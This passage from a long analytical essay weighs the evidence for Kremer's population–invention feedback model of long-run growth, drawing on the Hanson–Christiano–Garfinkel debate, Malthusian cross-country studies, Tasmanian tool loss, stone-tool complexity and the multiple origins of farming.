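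Christiano's explanation for apparent jumps in world growth is that a faster-growing region makes up a rising share of world output. Suppose a region with 2% of output grows by 1% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 0.1%. World growth is then about 0.12%. After 500 years, the region produces almost two thirds of world output, and world growth has risen to nearly 0.7%. The world total shows something like a revolution, although neither the region nor the rest of the world has changed its growth rate.

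This is the same arithmetic as Hanson's sum of exponentials. For Christiano, though, the fast region is one of many that vary at random around a gradual acceleration, while for Hanson it is one where people have found a new kind of economy. We can't distinguish between these explanations using world totals, but we might be able to using regional records. Christiano was more willing to accept a real break at the start of farming, when people began to grow more food than they found.

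Garfinkel listed seven ways industrial economies differ from earlier ones, including their energy, schooling, transport and organised research. Christiano objected that a long list makes a sudden change less likely unless something explains why all seven changed together. If they changed independently, their combined effect would rise smoothly. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can fully explain why, and that historians have found causal links between several of them.

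Roodman gave a more technical reply, pointing out that Garfinkel mostly argued against a scale exponent of exactly 1, when the important question is whether B is above 0. Garfinkel agreed and explained that he had begun by testing a value of 1 and had not fully revised the essay.

He also complained that nobody in the debate except Kremer had properly defined a bad fit. If a model is a curve plus errors, and the errors can be anything, then every curve fits. A proper test has to state how the errors should behave, usually that they average zero and that one error doesn't help predict the next. Hanson's fit does poorly by this standard, since its main errors, he reports, come from waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. But Roodman's own model also fails a test of this kind, as the previous section described.

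The surprisingly high output of 1820 led Hanson to concede that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic," and he gives significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past. But he lacks a good theory of episodes. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials implies that every future revolution was already under way at the start. An industrial sector that doubled every 15 years until 1903 would have produced less than 1/10^38 of its 1903 output in AD 1, far less than one person produces. Hanson's minimum scale avoids this absurdity, but it isn't part of the equation he fitted.

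Garfinkel accepted the criticism about testing and said that an estimate of B significantly below 0.5 would count against the hyperbolic theory, provided it came from accurate population data for 5000 BC to 1700 and a sensible treatment of chance. He also liked that Roodman's model gives chance a large role. In about a quarter of its simulated histories from 10,000 BC, growth takes off before AD 1. This partly answers another commenter, who objected that the hyperbolic theory makes the Industrial Revolution look inevitable when historians find that it depended heavily on circumstances.

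The exchange ended without agreement. Holden Karnofsky had used the feedback between people and ideas in a series of essays about the importance of this century. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he says that the past data fit accelerating growth reasonably but ambiguously, and that he is far from confident.

### What each reading implies about the lag

One commenter on Garfinkel's essay traced part of the disagreement to how people measure time. If the chance of an acceleration comes with each doubling of output, the long forager period is only weak evidence against a continuous process, because Kremer's table has only two doublings between 300,000 and 10,000 BC. If the chance comes with each year, 290,000 years without a takeoff is strong evidence against it. The feedback theory implies the first measure, since growth in that theory depends on people and ideas rather than on the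 passage of time. The length of the lag alone therefore doesn't refute the theory, though a particular version can still predict far too short a wait, as Roodman's does.

The continuous reading makes a clearer prediction about how growth changed within the lag. On a hyperbola without losses, the growth rate is 1/(B × years left until the end date), so if the end date is fixed, the factor by which the rate rises between two dates does not depend on B.

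| Reading | Foragers' growth rate, 300,000–10,000 BC | Farmers' growth rate, 5000 BC–AD 1500 | What ended the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola ending in 2026 | rises about 25-fold | rises about 13-fold | nothing new; the curve steepened |
| Hanson | constant | constant | the economy reached a scale that allowed a new mode |
| Garfinkel | irregular | irregular, below a ceiling | for farming, unclear; for industry, a barrier fell |
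| Yakovenko | outside his data | roughly doubles | unknown for farming; fossil fuels for industry |

In Hanson's model, the appearance of modern humans makes no difference to growth. The hunting mode began with much earlier species and continued without accelerating, so population grew only by a factor of about two and a half between 300,000 and 10,000 BC. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson treats this steady growth as a test of the model. Human abilities should have grown at one fairly smooth rate throughout the forager era, even if disasters sometimes kept people from using them.

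A good record of forager technology could therefore distinguish between these readings. The hyperbola predicts that the growth rate only doubled between 300,000 and 150,000 BC, but rose about fourfold between 45,000 and 10,000 BC. Steady progress would favour Hanson, while long periods without progress, interrupted by bursts and losses, would favour Garfinkel's irregular past. Christiano accepts that no growth at all would count against the continuous view.

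Researchers would have to look at inventions as well as population. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the exchange, pointed out that a new technology raises output only until everyone who can use it has adopted it, and that its effect on total output depends on the size of its sector. A major improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming. Similarly, foragers could have invented better clothing or needles for thousands of years without greatly increasing the number of people their land could feed.

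Another test is to compare separate populations. If Kremer is right, larger groups should improve their technology faster even when they all live by foraging. In Hanson's model, size should matter little until a group is large enough to change modes, so the largest groups should change first. If a shared outside event ended the stagnation, groups of very different sizes should start to grow at about the same time.

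## Tests of the two links in the feedback

Kremer's feedback requires that better technology lead to more people instead of richer people, and that more people lead to faster invention. Researchers can test these two effects separately by comparing countries, islands and small groups, but not by using a single series for the whole world, because population and technology rose together.

### Did better technology lead to more people?

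*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared population density and average income across countries in AD 1, 1000 and 1500. Kremer had assumed, without testing it, the Malthusian prediction that countries with better technology would have more people per square kilometre but about the same income per person.

Ashraf and Galor measured technology indirectly, by the number of years since most people within a country's present borders took up farming. They followed Jared Diamond's argument that early farmers had a head start because they could support people who didn't produce food, and these people developed writing, science and technology. As a check, they used an archaeological atlas that grades past cultures on a three-point scale. Countries with a longer history of farming had higher grades for communications, industry and transport in both AD 1 and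 1000.

This measure also helps with reverse causation. A crowded country might have better technology because it is crowded, which is the other link in Kremer's feedback. But most countries took up farming before AD 1, so their density in 1500 can't have affected when they did. A third factor, such as people's skills, could still have caused both early farming and a dense population later.

To deal with that possibility, Ashraf and Galor counted the species of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication that lived in each region in prehistory. A region with many such species was likely to start farming early. Ashraf and Galor assume that the wild species affected later population only through the date of farming, because crops and livestock later spread to other places, some of which were more fertile. They then estimated the effect again, using only the differences in farming dates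 that the species counts predict.

Across 147 countries, those that had farmed for twice as long had about 2.1 times the population density in 1500, after adjusting for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent. The method based on wild species, which covers 96 countries, gives a figure of about 4.2 times. Income estimates exist for only 31 countries. Among these, countries that had farmed for twice as long had 2.5 times the density but only 12% more income, and the income difference was not statistically significant.

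That doesn't prove the effect on income was zero. The margin of error is wide enough for incomes to have been about a third higher, and the sample was too small to use the wild-species method on income. The population figures also come from an atlas by McEvedy and Jones, who made guesses based on a region's economy, so part of the result could be built into the data. Ashraf and Galor got similar results with Maddison's population figures, but Maddison had used the same atlas.

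Another test compared changes over time, which removes the influence of anything fixed about a country, such as its soil. In countries where technology had improved more between 1000 BC and AD 1, population density changed more over the next thousand years, while income was relatively unaffected.

Together, these results are fairly good evidence that better technology mostly produced more people in farming societies. They can't confirm Kremer's assumption that a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people, because a farming history twice as long doesn't mean technology twice as good. They also include no direct evidence about foragers before farming, who account for nearly all of the human lag.

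### Three claims about numbers and ideas

The effect of population on technology is harder to test, partly because people often merge three claims about it:

- Larger groups keep more skills, because a skill that many people know is less likely to die out.
- Larger groups invent more in total, because they contain more potential inventors.
- Total invention rises in proportion to numbers, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas.

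A larger population could have more tools because it invents them faster, or because it loses fewer skills even if it invents no faster. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) treats invention and loss as separate mechanisms.

In the equations from earlier sections, keeping more skills reduces the drain (d), which makes takeoff easier but leaves the scale exponent unchanged. If larger populations invent more in total, ψ is above 0. It equals 1 only if invention is proportional to population, which Kremer's simple model requires for its scale exponent of 1.

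### Regions cut off by rising seas

Melting ice raised the seas around 10,000 BC and flooded the land bridges between several regions of the world. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. If people were spread evenly over the land at first, larger regions began with more people, so they should have advanced faster during the 11,500 years before Columbus.

Levels of technology in 1500 fit this order. The Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

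| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | none given |

Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. But Flinders is a poor test of technology. At the starting density he assumes, about 21 people would have lived there, and a group that small can die out through bad luck whatever tools it has.

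The odds also assume that nothing else about a large region helps technology. But Diamond attributes early farming partly to climate, the size and orientation of continents, and the local supply of plants and animals that people could domesticate. Ashraf and Galor's method works only because the number of such species predicts when farming began. Eurasia could have led because it had better crops and animals, even if the number of people made no difference. With only four or five regions, we can't adjust for this.

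Land quality also affects the density figures. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than Australia, contrary to the predicted order. Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a fairly good climate.

He starts every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre, the world average in 10,000 BC according to McEvedy and Jones, and picks the constant in his growth equation that gives the right density for the Old World. He predicts that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change, which is roughly correct. For the Americas, he predicts less than a sixth of the recorded density of 0.36. If he instead assumes 10 million people in 10,000 BC and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, his prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2, still well below the recorded density.

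The constant is also too high, more than six times the value from his regressions on world population. It implies that the Old World was growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500 and that its population would have reached infinity around 1573. In his table, world population grew by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. The isolated regions therefore fit the simple equation badly. They do support the claim that larger populations advanced faster, but only weakly, because the regions also differed in species and climate.

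### What Tasmania lost

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when it was joined to Australia. When Europeans arrived, they found about 4,000 people with the simplest technology of any society known at the time. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, puts the Tasmanian tool kit at about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland, 200 km across the strait, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes.

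Tasmanians had also given up at least one technology. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record around 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear at about the same time, although one critic thinks the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat finer.

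Henrich explains this with a model of imperfect copying. Everyone tries to learn a skill from its best practitioner. Most end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next teacher. The average skill changes in each generation by

−m + v · (0.577 + ln N)

A skill improves if the number of people learning from one another, N, is above a threshold, and deteriorates if N is below it. The threshold is higher for skills that are harder to copy. It depends on m, how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and v, how widely the copies vary. If m is six times v, about 230 learners are enough to maintain a skill, but if m is eight times v, it takes about 1,700.

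Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners for any one skill, since men and women did different work and children and old people wouldn't have taken up new techniques. An island with that many learners could improve its stone tools while losing more difficult skills. But he had no measurements of m and v for real tools, so the model shows only that such losses are possible, not that they happened in Tasmania.

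He also considers climate, which is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A cold maritime climate might have made the missing tools not worth having, but the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder place, also hunted seals and birds, and had nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. There were at least twice as many of them, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

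Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject Henrich's account. They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to produce by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were harder to make. If so, contrary to Henrich's model, the hardest skills were not the ones lost. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich describes as crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull along while swimming.

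They also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best practitioner. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents. When learners copy only their parents or only the most common method, larger populations have no advantage. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people commonly learn from their parents first and then copy someone who does better. In Henrich's equation, this mixture slows change but does not alter the threshold.

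Their reply is convincing about the model, because the model needs only some copying of successful people, and there is evidence for this from several societies. The critics have the better argument about Tasmania. Henrich says Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" most of the missing tools, but only a tool they once had can show that small groups lose skills. Bone tools are the clear case of a loss, but it is doubtful that they were hard to make. Henrich suggests that people used some of them to make warm clothing, which would mean that two skills disappeared together.

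The Torres Islands, in the north of Vanuatu, may be another case like Tasmania. The first settlers must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early twentieth century, the islanders had only flimsy bamboo craft that were useless for fishing, although they had wood suitable for canoes. Henrich admits that the evidence from these islands isn't detailed enough to favour his model over others.

### Tool kits of islanders, farmers and foragers

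Results from many societies depend less on any one of them. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, studied fishing tools on ten Pacific islands or island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted both the tools and their working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit and a baited crab trap as sixteen, the science writer Matt Ridley explained in a newspaper column. Places with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools.

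Islands suit this kind of test because it is fairly clear who could learn from whom, but the data classify contact with other islands only as low or high, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that neither the Pacific nor the Tasmanian data support Henrich's model.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) similarly found that among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger populations had more types of tools and more complex ones.

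Studies of foragers have mostly found no such pattern. *Tool use as adaptation* (2013) describes a study by Collard and others of North American hunter-gatherers between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. Environmental risk, the danger that a food source would fail, best explained their tool kits. People who faced more of this risk seem to have protected themselves with more specialised tools.

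In their review, Vaesen and colleagues counted only studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, and found eight. Two of these, one of Pacific islanders and one of farmers and herders, supported an effect of population size. The other six did not. Four of those six linked complexity only to environmental risk, and a fifth linked it to both risk and how often people moved. Collard took part in much of this research, including studies that supported the effect and studies that did not, so the eight are not fully independent.

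Henrich and colleagues object that the studies of foragers counted only the people in each group, while their theory is about the number of people who share information, including neighbours the group learned from. This is reasonable, especially on a continent where many groups were in contact. But it also weakens the positive result for farmers and herders, who had neighbours too. The theory will be hard to test properly until researchers measure contact as carefully as population.

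Even a strong correlation would not show whether population improves tools or tools increase population. Better fishing gear can feed more people, so large populations and good tools would go together even if population had no effect on invention. Ashraf and Galor's results make this a serious possibility for farmers. The critics suggest another explanation, that larger societies have more specialists, who spend longer practising a craft. This would still count as an effect of population for Kremer's purposes, although it works differently from the copying Henrich describes.

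### Group size in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers set the size of each group, so the direction of cause is clear. *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex and colleagues, 2013) used a computer game in which groups of 2 to 16 players made a simple tool, an arrowhead, and a harder one, a fishing net. Larger groups lost less knowledge, improved their designs more often and were more likely to retain both skills. These results fit Henrich's model and support the claim that larger groups invent more in total.

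Contact between players matters as well as their number. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd compared groups of the same size, some fully connected and others only partly. Players in the fully connected groups tended to copy whoever was doing best, so they soon had similar solutions. The partly connected groups kept a wider variety of solutions and combined them into complex ones that the fully connected groups never reached. People who are completely isolated miss out on useful ideas, but too much contact can lead everyone to settle on the same approach too early.

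*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports a negative result from an experiment with paper planes. In each generation, participants could learn from one, two or four people. Flight distance improved over the generations only when participants learned from one person, and the improvement was about the same as when people worked alone. Those who saw more planes may have had too much to remember, which made it harder to copy the best one.

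But even in this experiment, larger groups had more ideas. They produced a greater variety of planes and gave people access to better ones, yet they failed to pass on the good designs. If foragers had the same difficulty, a growing population wouldn't necessarily have produced faster progress.

These experiments show that larger groups can help people both keep skills and find improvements, though the advantage depends on the task and on how people learn. The sessions had at most 16 players, so the results may not apply to thousands of foragers passing skills to their children over many generations.

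### Does invention rise in proportion to numbers?

The tool-kit studies do not directly test proportional invention. They count the tools people had at one date, while Kremer's exponent describes how quickly people invent. Inferring the exponent from tool counts requires a model of how people gain and lose tools, and these models differ widely.

*Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) assumes that each person has some chance of inventing a tool, so total invention rises with population. It also assumes that a larger population is less likely to lose any given tool. Together, these assumptions make the number of tools rise with the square of population, or with the fourth power when people invent by combining existing tools.

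The effect of population is far weaker in Henrich's model, where improvement depends on the logarithm of the number of learners. Going from 8 million to 16 million learners raises the rate of improvement only as much as going from 800 to 1,600. If skill in his equation stands for the logarithm of technology, and better technology feeds more people, then population follows the double exponential of Lee's model and never reaches infinity. Henrich's work therefore supports a feedback between people and ideas, but not the hyperbolic one that Kremer describes.

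Henrich and colleagues also mention research that links population size to innovation rates, including a study of cities. Cities share ideas and attract inventive people from elsewhere, so comparing them can't show how much a larger world population would speed up invention.

Kremer's isolated regions cover enough time for a rough estimate of the scale exponent, B. If we keep his starting densities but let B vary, a single curve passes through the recorded figures for both the Old World and the Americas when B is about 0.4. This curve implies that the Old World was growing by about 0.15% a year in 1500, which is much more realistic than 1.4%. Its prediction for Australia is worse, at 0.08 people per square kilometre instead of 0.026. With 10 million people in 10,000 BC instead of 4 million, the best value of B rises to nearly 0.6.

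These values are close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55, but they depend on just two regions with different crops and animals. They don't show that invention rises less than proportionally with population, because B also depends on whether new ideas get harder to find.

Growth at these speeds is also too fast to explain the human lag. With the constant Kremer chose for the isolated regions, a single population of 1 million would reach infinity in about 30,000 years. With a B of 0.4, it would take about 19,000. For the wait to last 300,000 years without any losses, foragers would have to have lived in isolated pools of about 100,000 people each on Kremer's curve, or about 1,200 each on the curve with the lower exponent. A pool of 1,200 people would have few learners for any one skill, and by Henrich's model the harder skills would have been at risk of dying out.

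## What the archaeological record says about invention before farming

If land's exponent is one third, the hyperbola that ends in 2026 implies that foragers' technology almost tripled between 300,000 and 10,000 BC. It would have improved by about 26% in the first 150,000 years, and by about 57% between 45,000 and 10,000 BC. Archaeology can't confirm the curve directly, because nobody could use scattered stones and bones to detect a 26% improvement in how well people got food. It can show whether people built on earlier inventions, whether inventions came faster towards the end, and whether those inventions lasted.

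### How many steps it takes to make a stone tool

Only stone tools have a record long enough for the first of these tests. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated toolmaking was at different dates by counting procedural units, the separate steps in making a tool, such as preparing the edge of a stone before striking a flake off it. Their sample covered 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*.

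To set a baseline for how complicated a tool can be when its maker has inherited no knowledge, the researchers used tools made by apes, tools made by people who had never worked stone before, and the results of random flaking. According to Scientific American, these usually took one to six steps to make.

| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline (apes, novices, random flaking) | 1–6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
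| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | up to 18 |

For more than 2.5 million years, toolmakers did little that a novice couldn't work out alone. Their tools clearly exceeded that level only after about 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault take this as the beginning of cumulative culture, in which skills build up over generations until no single person could invent them. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds that cumulative culture may have begun before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. Hearths and wooden structures also date from roughly this period.

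Kremer's model assumes that each generation adds to what earlier ones knew. If Paige and Perreault are right, that was hardly true for the first 400,000 years of his data, which start in 1,000,000 BC. But modern humans inherited cumulative culture from their predecessors, so its absence can't explain the human lag.

The step count rises faster later on, which fits an accelerating curve. It fits a single jump 600,000 years ago as well, and three periods are too few to tell which is right. Since the last period includes the entire human lag, the comparison can't show whether progress sped up during that lag. A maximum is also a poor measure of progress, because larger samples tend to contain more extreme cases.

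A technique can also be useful without being complex. For example, soaking the poison out of nuts can feed many people and requires no elaborate tool. *Complexity and technological evolution* makes the related argument that, in studies of modern technology, a growing number of inventions doesn't show that technology is becoming more complex. Kremer's model is about how many people a given area can feed, which is only loosely connected to the number of steps in making a stone tool.

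The oldest tools suggest that basic skills could persist. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in time between dated African sites of the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple flaked stones. They found none long enough to imply that people had forgotten how to make such tools. But if a novice can work out the technique, people could have lost it and rediscovered it without leaving a visible gap.

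### A revolution 50,000 years ago, or none

The idea of a "human revolution" comes from a cluster of inventions that archaeologists first found in Europe. From about 45,000 years ago, people there made long stone blades and carved bone, antler and ivory. They also wore jewellery, stored food and exchanged materials over long distances. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri Manuel Will* notes that influential books by Jared Diamond and Yuval Harari spread the story that a sudden mental change led to these inventions.

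In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks concluded that people in Africa had developed modern behaviour gradually and later carried it to other continents. Much of the package once thought to have appeared all at once, including blades, bone tools, pigments and fishing, is found at African sites tens of thousands of years older than the European ones. Its parts appear there at different places and dates.

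Scerri and Will (2023) go further in *The revolution that still isn't*, finding no date at which the innovations all appear together and no steady build-up across Africa. Innovations begin at different times in different regions, last for different lengths of time, and sometimes vanish and return. They attribute much of this to population size and contact between populations.

Some of the apparent gaps must come from poor preservation. Stibbard-Hawkes, an anthropologist who studies the possessions of hunter-gatherers, warns against judging people's minds by the objects that survive. Wood, hide and string rot, so a group that decorated only these materials would leave no trace of its art. But preservation can't easily explain why durable things such as shell beads appear and disappear from the record.

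Defenders of a late revolution can reply that early inventions that didn't spread matter less than later ones that did. Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, cite the archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef, who regards South African bone tools and jewellery from about 77,000 years ago as isolated finds with no lasting effect. This is a fair point about the objects' consequences, but it is no reason to think their makers lacked modern minds.

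The hyperbola also predicts a late cluster of inventions. About two fifths of the curve's population doublings between 300,000 and 10,000 BC come after 45,000 BC, in the last eighth of the period. A burst of invention at that time is therefore consistent with the feedback theory, whether or not human brains changed.

The losses are harder to reconcile with the simple model, in which technology never declines and everyone shares one pool of ideas. They fit better with a model of separate groups, each with its own small pool of ideas, where skills can die out. *The origins of human cumulative culture* treats this separation as partly useful, because groups that developed different innovations could combine them when they met. On that view, contact between groups, which Kremer's equation leaves out, may have mattered as much as total population.

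### Gradual change in the brain

The braincase kept getting rounder until perhaps 35,000 years ago, so people's inventiveness may have changed during the human lag. In Kremer's equation, doubling each person's inventiveness speeds up growth exactly as much as doubling the population. A gradual mental change could therefore produce an acceleration that looks like the effect of a larger population.

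In one version of this idea, some researchers proposed that a recent mutation in FOXP2, a gene involved in speech, had made modern language possible. Geneticists then found the same variant in Neanderthals, as American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* reports. Pigments, pierced beads and burials associated with Neanderthals also cast doubt on the claim that only *Homo sapiens* used symbols.

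In *When did humans evolve to become fully human?*, Longrich separates skulls and genes, which are evidence about brains, from artefacts, which are evidence about culture. Brains may have become modern before culture did. Even people with the same kind of brain can have very different cultures. In 1500, some lived in large Eurasian cities, while others lived in Tasmanian camps with about two dozen kinds of tool.

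Biological change may still have made a modest contribution. Scerri and Will reject a direct link between the African finds and a change in the brain, but nobody can measure how inventive people were 100,000 years ago. The slow rounding of the braincase could have affected thought a little, a lot or not at all. If it mattered, part of the early acceleration had a cause outside the simple feedback.

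### Why nobody farmed in the ice age

*Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001) argues that farming couldn't have developed during the last ice age. The Pleistocene was the epoch of repeated ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm period of the past 11,600 years.

Besides being cold, the ice-age climate was very dry over large areas, and the air contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. With less carbon dioxide, plants grow more slowly and lose more water while taking in the gas. Two models cited by Richerson and colleagues imply that land plants and soils held a third less carbon, or even 60% less, at the height of the ice age than in the Holocene.

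The climate was also unstable. Sediments off California suggest that water temperatures there swung by about 8°C over centuries and millennia, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Richerson and colleagues think that floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Foragers could switch to whichever plants did well that year, but a farmer who relied on one or two crops would have lost them too often.

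Learning to farm also takes a long time. In the Near East, one of the fastest cases, people took about 4,000 years to get from ordinary foraging to settled farming villages. They had to find a balanced diet with less meat, reorganise the year's work and change the plants through repeated sowing. An ice-age climate could change completely several times in that period.

Once farming was possible, it tended to spread because it could feed more people from the same land. Farmers outnumbered neighbouring foragers and often displaced or absorbed them. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet, because groups rarely moved back to foraging.

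They also reject the theory that people took up farming once the world had slowly filled up, because populations grow too quickly for that. If 10,000 people had spread across the Old World and their population could grow by 1% a year when food was plentiful, then in about 1,400 years it would have reached 99% of the number that foraging could support. Humans therefore had time to fill the available land many times over before farming began. This supports the Malthusian part of Kremer's model, since technology and climate limited the population over long periods, not the speed of reproduction.

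The most serious objection is that modern humans already existed during the previous warm period, from about 126,000 to 116,000 years ago, but no one has found any sign that they farmed. Richerson and colleagues reply that those people were probably not mentally or culturally capable of developing agriculture. They also suggest that earlier warm periods were shorter or less stable than ours. But some of the evidence they cite indicates that the previous one was stable for about 10,000 years, and carbon dioxide levels then were higher than in the Holocene. Climate alone therefore doesn't explain why farming began in one warm period and not the other.

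### Stagnation that needs a shock to end it

Dow and Reed's model explains how foragers could stay at the same level of technology for thousands of years. It represents the technique for getting each food as a string of zeros and ones, where more correct digits mean a bigger yield. Children copy their elders many times, making occasional mistakes, and keep any version that works better. The next generation adopts the best version anyone has found.

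Techniques improve with regular use until they are as good as they can be. Techniques for foods that nobody eats stay poor because nobody practises them. A band of expert deer hunters might live among hares for thousands of years without catching them, because until they became skilled at catching hares, they would get more food from another hour of hunting deer. Dow and Reed call this a stagnation trap.

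A better climate can free people from the trap. Suppose every food becomes more plentiful by the same percentage. The population grows, more hunters pursue the deer, and each extra hour of hunting yields less. Eventually hares are worth trying, and people get better at catching them. If the climate then worsens, the new skill may still allow a larger population than before. A worse climate never pushes people to try new foods if it affects all foods equally, but it can if it mainly harms the usual ones.

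Archaeological evidence from south-west Asia suggests that population grew before tools improved, which supports one link in Kremer's feedback. Judging by the effects of hunting on small animals, the population there seems to have grown before blade tools appeared about 44,000 years ago. Later, people began eating more small, fast animals before they had the nets and specialised points best suited to catching them. In both cases, the climate had become milder first.

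In Dow and Reed's model, larger groups also learn faster, because the chance that a technique improves rises with the total time people spend using it. But the improvement stops when the technique is perfect, and growth then returns to zero, so the model doesn't produce a long acceleration. They think continuous feedback became possible only after farming began, when people could experiment with planting, weeding and breeding as well as harvesting.

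Dow and Reed cite regional studies from Europe, Peru, Australia and Tasmania as evidence of stagnation. These studies, some of which use radiocarbon counts, mostly show populations that stayed level or followed the climate. Dow and Reed argue that even very slow growth would have become visible over 10,000 years or less. But the hyperbola grows too slowly in this period for that argument to rule it out. Its population rises by only about 37% between 35,000 and 25,000 BC, an increase that a few climatic swings could easily hide.

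Dow and Reed explain slow progress in the ice-age north by saying that climate shocks came too often for new techniques to mature, and slow progress in the tropics by saying that the shocks were too small. Both explanations are plausible, but together they make it hard to say what climate history would count against the model. Dow and Reed's measure of success also excludes art and ornament, so the model doesn't explain the whole disputed package of modern behaviour.

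### Farming begins in many places at once

Farming provides a clearer test of whether population size or an outside event determined the timing of invention. Richerson and colleagues count about ten probable independent origins, two of them disputed. The well-established ones each began with local plants, and none seems to have had farming neighbours at the time.

The table combines two sets of dates. The older estimates come from Birchenall's *Population and Technology* (2007), which took them from an earlier survey. The evidence in the last column comes from Richerson and colleagues.

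| Region | Older estimate of when farming began | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Near East | 10,000 years ago | domestication after about 11,600 years ago |
| South China | 8,500 years ago | – |
| North China | 7,750 years ago | advanced farming by 8,500 years ago |
| Central Mexico | 4,750 years ago | squash by 10,000 and maize by 6,200 years ago |
| South-central Andes | 4,500 years ago | – |
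| Eastern United States | 4,500 years ago | local crops by about 6,000 years ago |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4,000 years ago | – |

The dates depend heavily on whether a first crop or a complete farming economy counts as the start of farming. Either way, all these regions took up farming within about 8,000 years of each other, less than 3% of the time modern humans have existed.

Birchenall cites a genetic estimate that, before farming, 73 out of every 100 people lived in Africa, 18 in Europe and 9 in East Asia. In the simple feedback model, the smaller of two isolated populations with the same technology takes longer to make the same progress. A population one eighth the size of another, roughly East Asia's size relative to Africa's, takes eight times as long if the scale exponent is 1, and about three times as long with Roodman's exponent of 0.55.

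So if Africans had needed 40,000 years to get from some earlier level of technology to farming, East Asians working alone should have needed about 320,000 years, or about 125,000 with the lower exponent. But farming seems to have started thousands of years earlier in China than in sub-Saharan Africa. The timing of farming in the Americas is just as hard to explain by population size. Small groups first settled there only about 15,000 years ago, yet people were growing squash within about 5,000 years.

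A shared trigger explains this much better. If the end of the ice age made farming possible everywhere, large and small populations could have started farming within a few thousand years of each other.

The African comparison needs some caution because Birchenall's paper is a preliminary draft, and its population shares describe breeding populations, not head counts. Birchenall acknowledges that high genetic diversity in Africa could also mean that the population was older instead of larger. Africa had few large-seeded grasses and no suitable mammals to domesticate, so farming may have started late there more because of the local species than because of population size. These doubts weaken the claim that population size had no effect, but they don't explain why farming appeared in so many places after such a long absence.

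Climate doesn't explain the order in which regions started farming very well, either. The Near East started soon after the ice age, while other regions started thousands of years later in the same warm period, and some never developed farming. Kremer's broad ranking of the continents in 1500 still stands. The climate could have made farming possible, while population, contact and local species affected how soon people took it up.

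A stronger reply from defenders of the feedback is that it could explain the long trend toward farming even if the climate determined when farming began. All the early farmers descended from people who had shared a good deal of technology before they dispersed. By the end of the ice age, their descendants may have been close to farming in many places, held back only by the climate. People beside the Sea of Galilee were already eating many wild seeds during the ice age, and the basic tools for processing plants existed at least 10,000 years before the Holocene.

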